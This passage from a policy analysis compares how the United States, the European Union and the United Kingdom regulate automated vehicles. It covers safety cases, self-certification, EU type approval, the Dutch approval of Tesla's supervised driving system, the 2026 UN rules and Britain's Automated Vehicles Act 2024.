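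The House Transportation Committee approved the bill on 22 May by 62 votes to 2, but progress then stalled. The Senate was still writing its own version in June (Roll Call, *‘Time’s a-ticking’ on highway bill, senators acknowledge*, 2026). In July the House committee's chairman, Sam Graves, postponed the full House vote until after the August recess (Ogozalek, *Graves*, 2026). Congress then extended the existing transport programmes to 11 December (Obando, *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11*, 2026).

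In *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the campaign group Transportation for America after the November elections, Davis (2026) urged the House to abandon the bill. Davis objected that the Democrat likely to lead the committee wanted to use it as the starting point for a new bill. The truck provisions may therefore return in 2027 even if this bill lapses.

### Flexibility and verification

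Developers mainly want one national set of rules. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation told the House that national standards would help America lead the world in automated vehicles. Don Burnette, who runs the driverless-truck company Kodiak AI, made a similar case for the truck provisions. The case for uniform rules is stronger for a truck that crosses four states in a day than for a robotaxi that stays in Phoenix. But Trucking Dive reports that differing state rules have not slowed Kodiak's deployment across the Southwest, Southeast and Midwest, so the need may be less urgent than the industry suggests.

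Supporters also value flexibility. Marc Scribner, of the libertarian Reason Foundation, told Reason (2026) that there is not yet an agreed performance standard for driverless vehicles or an agreed way to test for it. NHTSA's timetable supports this, with a target of January 2029 for driving standards. In the meantime, a safety case lets each developer justify its own design, so a company with a new kind of sensor does not have to wait for NHTSA to write a test for it.

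That is a good reason to require an argument instead of a fixed test, but not to leave the argument unread, which is what critics have focused on. Brooks compared the safety case to a quiz that manufacturers "write themselves, grade themselves, and never have to turn in". He was criticising the January draft. The February text met some of his complaints about state law but still does not require manufacturers to submit their safety cases routinely. Brooks also objected that the bill ignores driver assistance. Tesla would not have needed a safety case for the Autopilot system in the Key Largo crash, because it was Level 2.

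In a March letter, the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) objected to letting 80,000-pound trucks operate on companies' "unverified assertions", Land Line reported. OOIDA represents truckers, who have an obvious interest in keeping driverless trucks off the road, but it is right that the SELF DRIVE Act would not require anyone in government to check a safety case before deployment.

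OOIDA also had a precedent in electronic logging devices, which record how long truckers have been driving. Manufacturers certify these devices themselves, and federal officials have recently had to clean up the register of approved devices, according to Overdrive's *OOIDA warns against driverless-truck-tech 'self-certification,' part of new bill*. The BUILD America 250 Act would tighten that system by requiring the department to verify each device's technical specifications, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *ANS BUILD America 250 Section by Section*. The bill would still let manufacturers certify their own automated driving software.

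### What a safety case adds if the company keeps it

The public learns nothing from a safety case that stays in the company's files. Writing one may still make the company's cars safer, because engineers who have to explain why a car will stay behind a school bus may discover that they cannot. It also creates a dated record of what the company believed before a crash. NHTSA could request that record on the first day of an investigation, and a victim's lawyers could seek it in court. When NHTSA investigated Waymo's school bus fault, it waited seven weeks to ask the company for an explanation. With a safety case already written, the agency could have started from that explanation and looked for the step that had failed.

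If companies had to file their safety cases before release, NHTSA could see a design without first suspecting a problem. It could also compare developers and notice when one had considered a hazard that the others had missed. Filing would take the companies little extra work, since they would already have written the document.

Reading the cases would take the agency more time. Suppose ten developers each released twelve versions a year, and NHTSA spent 953 hours on each case, as it expected to for an AV STEP application. The reviews would take about 114,000 hours a year, the work of roughly 55 full-time staff. If only two versions a year from each developer needed a full review, about nine people could do it. Whether the agency really reviewed the cases filed would therefore depend largely on the definition of a "version".

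An independent audit would move much of that work to an assessor, at a cost of perhaps $800,000 for a full assessment, based on NHTSA's estimate for AV STEP. The assessor would also test the evidence, which an official cannot easily do by reading a document. European regulators already combine audits with approval. But auditors can fail. In 2006, a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared a safety case that did not address the design flaw behind the fire, and an independent adviser had supported it. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found that the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years. A robotaxi developer with millions of safe miles could easily make the same assumption about its vehicles.

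Publication would bring in readers who do not share that assumption. If Waymo had published a claim that its cars wait until a school bus retracts its stop arm, the Austin school district could have compared that claim with its list of illegal passes. Other developers could also have checked whether their own cars might drive off to clear the way for a bus. As with crash reports, though, companies would probably write less frankly for publication, and they might leave out what NHTSA most needed to know.

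A company could instead file the full case with NHTSA and publish only its claims, the criteria it used to judge them, and the indicators that would prove them wrong. None of these would reveal its code or training data. OOIDA also wants the public to have direct access to performance data, which would let outsiders check whether the claims still held. The SELF DRIVE Act's quarterly mileage reports would help them do so, but the requirement would expire after five years unless NHTSA extended it for two more.

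## Approval before release in the European Union and the United Kingdom

Under the American bills, a developer would write a safety case that the government might never read. In the European Union, officials assess much the same material before a company can sell a driverless vehicle, through a process called type approval, which covers every vehicle of the same type. A manufacturer applies to a national authority, such as the KBA in Germany or the RDW in the Netherlands, and a "technical service", often a private testing company, carries out many of the checks. The other member states normally accept the approval.

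The manufacturer chooses the authority and pays the technical service, a weakness the system shares with the independent assessors in AV STEP. The system failed when European authorities approved diesel cars with software that Volkswagen used to cheat on emissions tests. American regulators exposed the cheating in 2015. In 2018 the EU passed a vehicle law that lets the European Commission, its executive body, test cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

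### How much of the design the authority sees

The EU's rules for vehicles that need no driver are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover robotaxis and shuttles in a predefined area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and cars that park themselves. Level 3 cars, which can hand control back to a human, come under a separate UN regulation. A company has to open three sets of documents to the authority:

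| Documents | Contents | Who keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Information document | Brief entries on the operational design domain, the sensors and their positions, the software's main blocks and the safety criteria | The authority, as part of the approval |
| Documentation package | What the system senses and controls, how it responds to hazards and failures, and how its parts connect | The authority, for at least ten years after production ends |
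| Confidential analysis | Hazard analyses, test plans and results | The company, which must let the authority inspect them |

The company must explain how the vehicle responds to an imminent collision, and its hazard analysis must cover situations in which the system misunderstands its surroundings, but the company doesn't have to hand over source code or a trained neural network. An assessor reviewing the explanation and the hazard analysis would probably have learned of Uber's one-second pause, and might have asked what happened to a pedestrian's track when the software reclassified her.

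These requirements suit conventional software better than end-to-end networks. A company must list every variable the system senses and describe how each one affects the vehicle's behaviour. An engineer can do that for hand-written rules, but not in useful detail for a network that turns camera images directly into a path. The company must also show how it arrived at the system's logic, and an authority could interpret this as covering the choice of training data.

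Assessors use spot checks to confirm that the safety argument is logical and that the company built what it described. They also audit the company's safety management system and issue a certificate that lasts at most three years. A company that loses the certificate may lose its vehicle approvals. Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan in 2018 and would have struggled to get a certificate.

### The safety target and the tests

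The regulation defines an unreasonable risk as a higher risk than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable service. The company must show that its system meets this standard both overall and in each situation that matters for safety. The requirement for each situation covers dangers that can be missed when the average crash record is good, as Waymo's is.

A footnote suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though a company can use another measure if it justifies the choice. At an average of 25 mph, that is 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, a little over a third of the American rate that RAND used. By RAND's formula, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death to show that it met the target, which would take a fleet of 1,500 vehicles running day and night more than two years. European authorities therefore can't demand statistical proof before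 release any more than NHTSA could.

The approval authority can demand tests, and simulation alone is not enough. The authority must conduct or witness a minimum set of physical tests that fit the vehicle's operational design domain. These include a dummy pedestrian crossing at 5 km/h, a cyclist crossing at 15 km/h, an officer's signal to stop, and road works marked by signs and cones. Waymo's cars later had trouble with cones and officers' signals. The authority chooses the combinations of speed, position and road layout so that a company can't easily tune its software to one known test.

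The regulation also specifies when a collision is avoidable. If a pedestrian steps out or a vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is more than

*v ÷ 2β + ρ + τ ÷ 2*

Here *v* is the closing speed, *β* is the car's hardest braking (6 m/s²), *ρ* is the time it takes to start braking (0.1 seconds), and *τ* is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). At 60 km/h, or 16.7 m/s, the threshold is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. A car that paused for one second before braking, as Uber's did, would need about 2.54 seconds. It would hit a dummy that stepped out two seconds ahead and fail the test, even if the examiner did not know about the pause.

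A separate rule requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view, but it applies only up to 60 km/h (37 mph) on urban and rural roads. The Uber car was travelling at about 44 mph. However, companies must consider scenarios in which people cross away from a crosswalk, which Uber had not programmed its software to expect.

The rule on what a vehicle does after a crash is looser. The vehicle must aim to stop and then reach a minimal risk condition, and it can't resume normal driving until checks confirm that it is safe. Cruise's car stopped for an instant, then pulled over to reach that condition while a woman was underneath it. A company could arguably have met the rule by describing that behaviour, unless an assessor asked how the car would know what it had hit.

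### Updates, reports and limits on numbers

The company assigns an identification number to the software that matters for approval, and must change the number when an update alters how an approved function works. Under a UN regulation on software updates, it also has to check whether each update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, return to the authority. Other updates can go out without further review. Any change to the sensors or their installation needs further assessment.

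A developer makes the first judgement about its own update, using a process the authority has certified. It could therefore release an update like the one behind Waymo's school bus fault without the authority reviewing it.

After release, a company must immediately notify the authorities of serious crashes. It has a month to report driving outside the operational design domain, a failure to stop safely when necessary, or a change made to correct a significant new safety problem. It must also report yearly totals per hour or kilometre driven, which would give officials the rates that outsiders often can't calculate for American fleets. But the regulation doesn't require anyone to publish these reports, so the European public may know less about a driving system than Americans can learn from published crash reports, even if European officials know much more than NHTSA.

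The EU's 2022 scheme also limits registrations to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year across the Union. The Commission had planned to write rules for unlimited production by July 2024. In an answer to a member of the European Parliament, the European Commission (2025) said it would lift the limit for automated valet parking in 2025 and for the other uses by 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) set the extra requirements for valet parking in March 2026. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), companies can now mass-produce those systems. The March rules did not lift the limit for robotaxis.

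Approval doesn't entitle a company to run a taxi service either, because member states still control traffic and local transport.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's supervised system

On 10 April 2026 the RDW approved Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), making the Netherlands the first European country to do so. The decision followed 18 months of testing, 1.6 million kilometres of European road data and checks against more than 400 requirements, according to The Next Web's *The Netherlands becomes the first European country to approve Tesla's FSD Supervised* (2026).

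Regulation 2022/1426 did not apply because the system is driver assistance. The RDW used UN Regulation 171, which covers such systems, together with Article 39 of the EU's 2018 vehicle law, a procedure for technology that existing rules don't yet allow. Under Article 39, a company must show that its vehicle is at least as safe as the rules require. One authority can then grant a provisional approval for its own country, and others may accept it. The approval covers the whole EU only if the Commission authorises it after a vote of the member states. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later. The RDW has pointed out that Ford had already used Article 39 for a hands-free motorway system.

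The European version of FSD Supervised differs from the American one, and the RDW says the two are not comparable. According to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the agency collected its own data and also used data from recent Teslas without the system. Comparing recent Teslas with each other would avoid the mismatch in vehicle age that Reuters found in Tesla's statistics.

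The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group, wrote to the RDW six days after the approval. In *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), ETSC objected that the system appeared to go beyond even the planned amendments to Regulation 171. In June, Sweden's transport authority urged the EU to reject the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits, according to Vimal's *Sweden may block EU approval of Tesla's self-driving software* (2026).

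NHTSA usually examines design choices such as a speed setting after complaints or crashes. In Europe, the speed setting in Tesla's system became an issue before any EU-wide approval. Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the Commission has confirmed that the system needs safety changes before that approval. Tesla has also stopped calling the system Full Self-Driving in Europe, where regulators had objected to the name.

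Still, drivers in several countries can already use Tesla's assisted-driving system. Nearly a dozen countries have followed the Netherlands in allowing it, according to *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026). *Finland approves Tesla assisted driving ahead of EU vote* (Euronews, 2026) reported Finland's decision in November. The committee of member states has discussed the application at two meetings without voting, and *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (Reuters, 2026) gives 15 December as the date of the next meeting.

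Outsiders had less opportunity to object in advance than in Zoox's case. NHTSA took public comments before it decided, but the RDW did not have to. The RDW published its explanation of the process only after the Dutch parliament had discussed the approval in June.

### One UN text for two legal systems

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments negotiate vehicle rules, adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. It adopted two versions because countries regulate cars in different ways.

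UN Regulation No 185 is for countries that use type approval. It falls under a 1958 agreement in which countries that apply a regulation accept each other's approvals under it. The other version, a Global Technical Regulation, falls under a 1998 agreement designed to include countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States. A government that votes for a global regulation must consider it through its own rulemaking process but does not have to adopt it.

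Both versions require a safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring and reporting after release. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks vehicle rules, the global version requires companies to test their systems in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. Vehicles must also record safety data. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the rules set no single pass mark for performance. According to a session record published by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on tests.

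That reliance makes the text easy to agree on but harder to use in the United States. In the Netherlands, an official can read a safety case and reject it. If NHTSA adopted the same text as a federal standard, the manufacturer would certify that its own safety case was good enough, as under the SELF DRIVE Act. NHTSA would also have to reconcile the text with the Safety Act's requirement that standards be objective.

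The new rules could still help NHTSA, because a company that wants to sell in Europe or Japan will have to prepare a safety case anyway and could give NHTSA a copy with little extra work. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as the beginning of a framework, not definitive proof that the technology works.

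### The British Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which became law on 20 May that year, lets the government authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. The government must write a statement of safety principles to guide that decision. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads overall.

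The careful driver is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, whose record includes drunk and reckless driving. It is also harder to measure, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for careful drivers. If they had half the average death rate, a vehicle would need twice as many miles without a death to show that it matched them. Officials will have to judge how the vehicle behaves in particular situations, much as examiners and courts already judge human drivers.

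Every authorised vehicle must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or developer, which is legally responsible for how it drives. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. Services with nobody able to take over the driving also need a licensed operator. A person who sits in the driver's seat while the vehicle drives itself can't be prosecuted for how it drives but remains responsible for matters such as insurance. In the United States, a court punished only the safety driver over Uber's crash in Tempe. Under the British scheme, the regulator could fine the authorised company or suspend its authorisation.

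A 2018 British law makes it easier for victims to get compensation. If an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Unlike the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case, the victim doesn't have to prove a defect. Britain can therefore require approval without giving up strong liability.

The 2024 Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false safety information or withhold relevant facts. The offence is more serious if the facts concern a danger that later leads to a death or serious injury, and managers can be liable along with the company. The offence covers conduct like Cruise's filing of an incomplete report about the woman its car had dragged. American prosecutors charged Cruise under a general law against obstructing investigations. The risk of a personal conviction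 might have led the people who approved the report to read it more carefully.

Other inspectors will investigate incidents to find causes and reduce future risk without assigning blame, as the NTSB does in the United States. A company may therefore speak more openly to them than to a prosecutor. The Act also restricts marketing that suggests an unauthorised car can drive itself, which could affect names like Full Self-Driving.

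The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 does not specify how much of a vehicle's technical design a company must disclose. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, whose work led to the Act, recommended that applicants submit a safety case, but the government must settle the details in secondary legislation. The government called for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025 and on the wider scheme that December, and planned to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027.

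The UK government brought forward pilots of driverless taxi and bus services to spring 2026. The pilots use a separate permit, and taxi-like services also need the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London. Waymo announced plans for services in London, as did Uber with the British developer Wayve.

### Has type approval slowed deployment?

Owens (2025), in *Enabling American Innovation Through a National Safety Framework for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that slow type-approval systems have held back automated vehicles in many countries. Owens, the former head of NHTSA, is now the chief legal officer of Nuro, which develops driving systems. He says that companies in those countries cannot sell or even test new technology until the government has written a standard or set up a pilot scheme. The dates seem to support him:

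| | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for driverless vehicles | State rules; no federal driving standard | August 2022 | Act passed in May 2024; full scheme planned for 2027 |
| Driverless taxis | Open to the public in Phoenix from October 2020 | Trials across several countries from 2026 | Pilots planned from spring 2026 |
| Limit on numbers | None if the car meets federal standards | 1,500 of each type a year | None in the Act |

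AFP's *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (2026) described the European trials as seven years behind schedule. A member of the European Parliament put the American fleet at about 1,000 highly automated vehicles in a question that the Commission answered in May 2025. By November 2026, Waymo's latest recalls alone covered 4,488 vehicles.

Tesla provides the clearest comparison because it wanted to sell a similar system in the United States and Europe. By February 2023, about 363,000 cars in the United States had Full Self-Driving. The first European approval came 38 months later, and EU-wide approval was still pending eight months after that. Regulation must have caused much of this delay. Whether the delay helped or harmed Europeans depends on how safe the American version was, which NHTSA is still investigating.

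The evidence on robotaxis is weaker. From 2022 a company could seek EU approval for up to 1,500 vehicles of each type per year, yet nearly four years later robotaxi trials were only starting. Waymo's fleet grew by about 1,400 cars between its recalls of late 2025 and late 2026, which would have fitted within the EU limit. The limit would probably have slowed Waymo earlier in 2025, when its fleet grew faster, and may have discouraged manufacturers from planning large European factories. But it can't explain why Europe had hardly any robotaxis.

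California also poses a problem for Owens's argument. He says it has the most overtly regulatory approach of any state, yet hosts a significant share of American testing. In June 2025, 30 companies had state permits to test with a human aboard, six could test without one and three could deploy commercially. Most of the companies had not reached commercial deployment even though the United States does not require federal approval, so developing a working system is probably a larger obstacle than paperwork. China's robotaxi companies also need official permits, and Baidu said in 2025 that it had more than 1,000 driverless vehicles.

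Investment may explain more of the gap. Google began its self-driving project, which became Waymo, in 2009, long before any government had written rules for driverless taxis. In 2024 Waymo raised $5.6bn, while Wayve, one of Europe's best-funded developers, raised about $1bn. Britain had let companies test on public roads without a special permit if a person was ready to take control, but no company comparable to Waymo emerged there. Owens could reply that investors chose the United States partly because of its rules. Both explanations could be true, and these dates can't separate the two effects.

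Market size is a less convincing explanation, since the EU has more people than the United States, but the EU market is more divided. Each approved system must follow the traffic rules of every country where it operates, and a robotaxi company may need local permission in each city. A single type approval does little to change these requirements. American developers also complain about differing state rules, but they could start in Phoenix and grow large before dealing with most of them.

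Countries that require type approval have sometimes had Level 3 cars before the United States. Honda released the first Level 3 car in Japan in 2021, and Mercedes began selling its Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, in Germany in May 2022, more than a year before American customers could use it. Both countries had a UN regulation that specified what a traffic-jam system had to do. These cases fit Owens's explanation, since he attributes the delay to the wait for a standard and expects developers to value certainty once one exists.

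In 2025 he worried that other countries would finish their rules first and attract the investment. The UN adopted its regulations in 2026, while NHTSA's driving standards are not due until 2029. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) described a series of approvals that came faster than expected, including for driverless lorries running between warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl.
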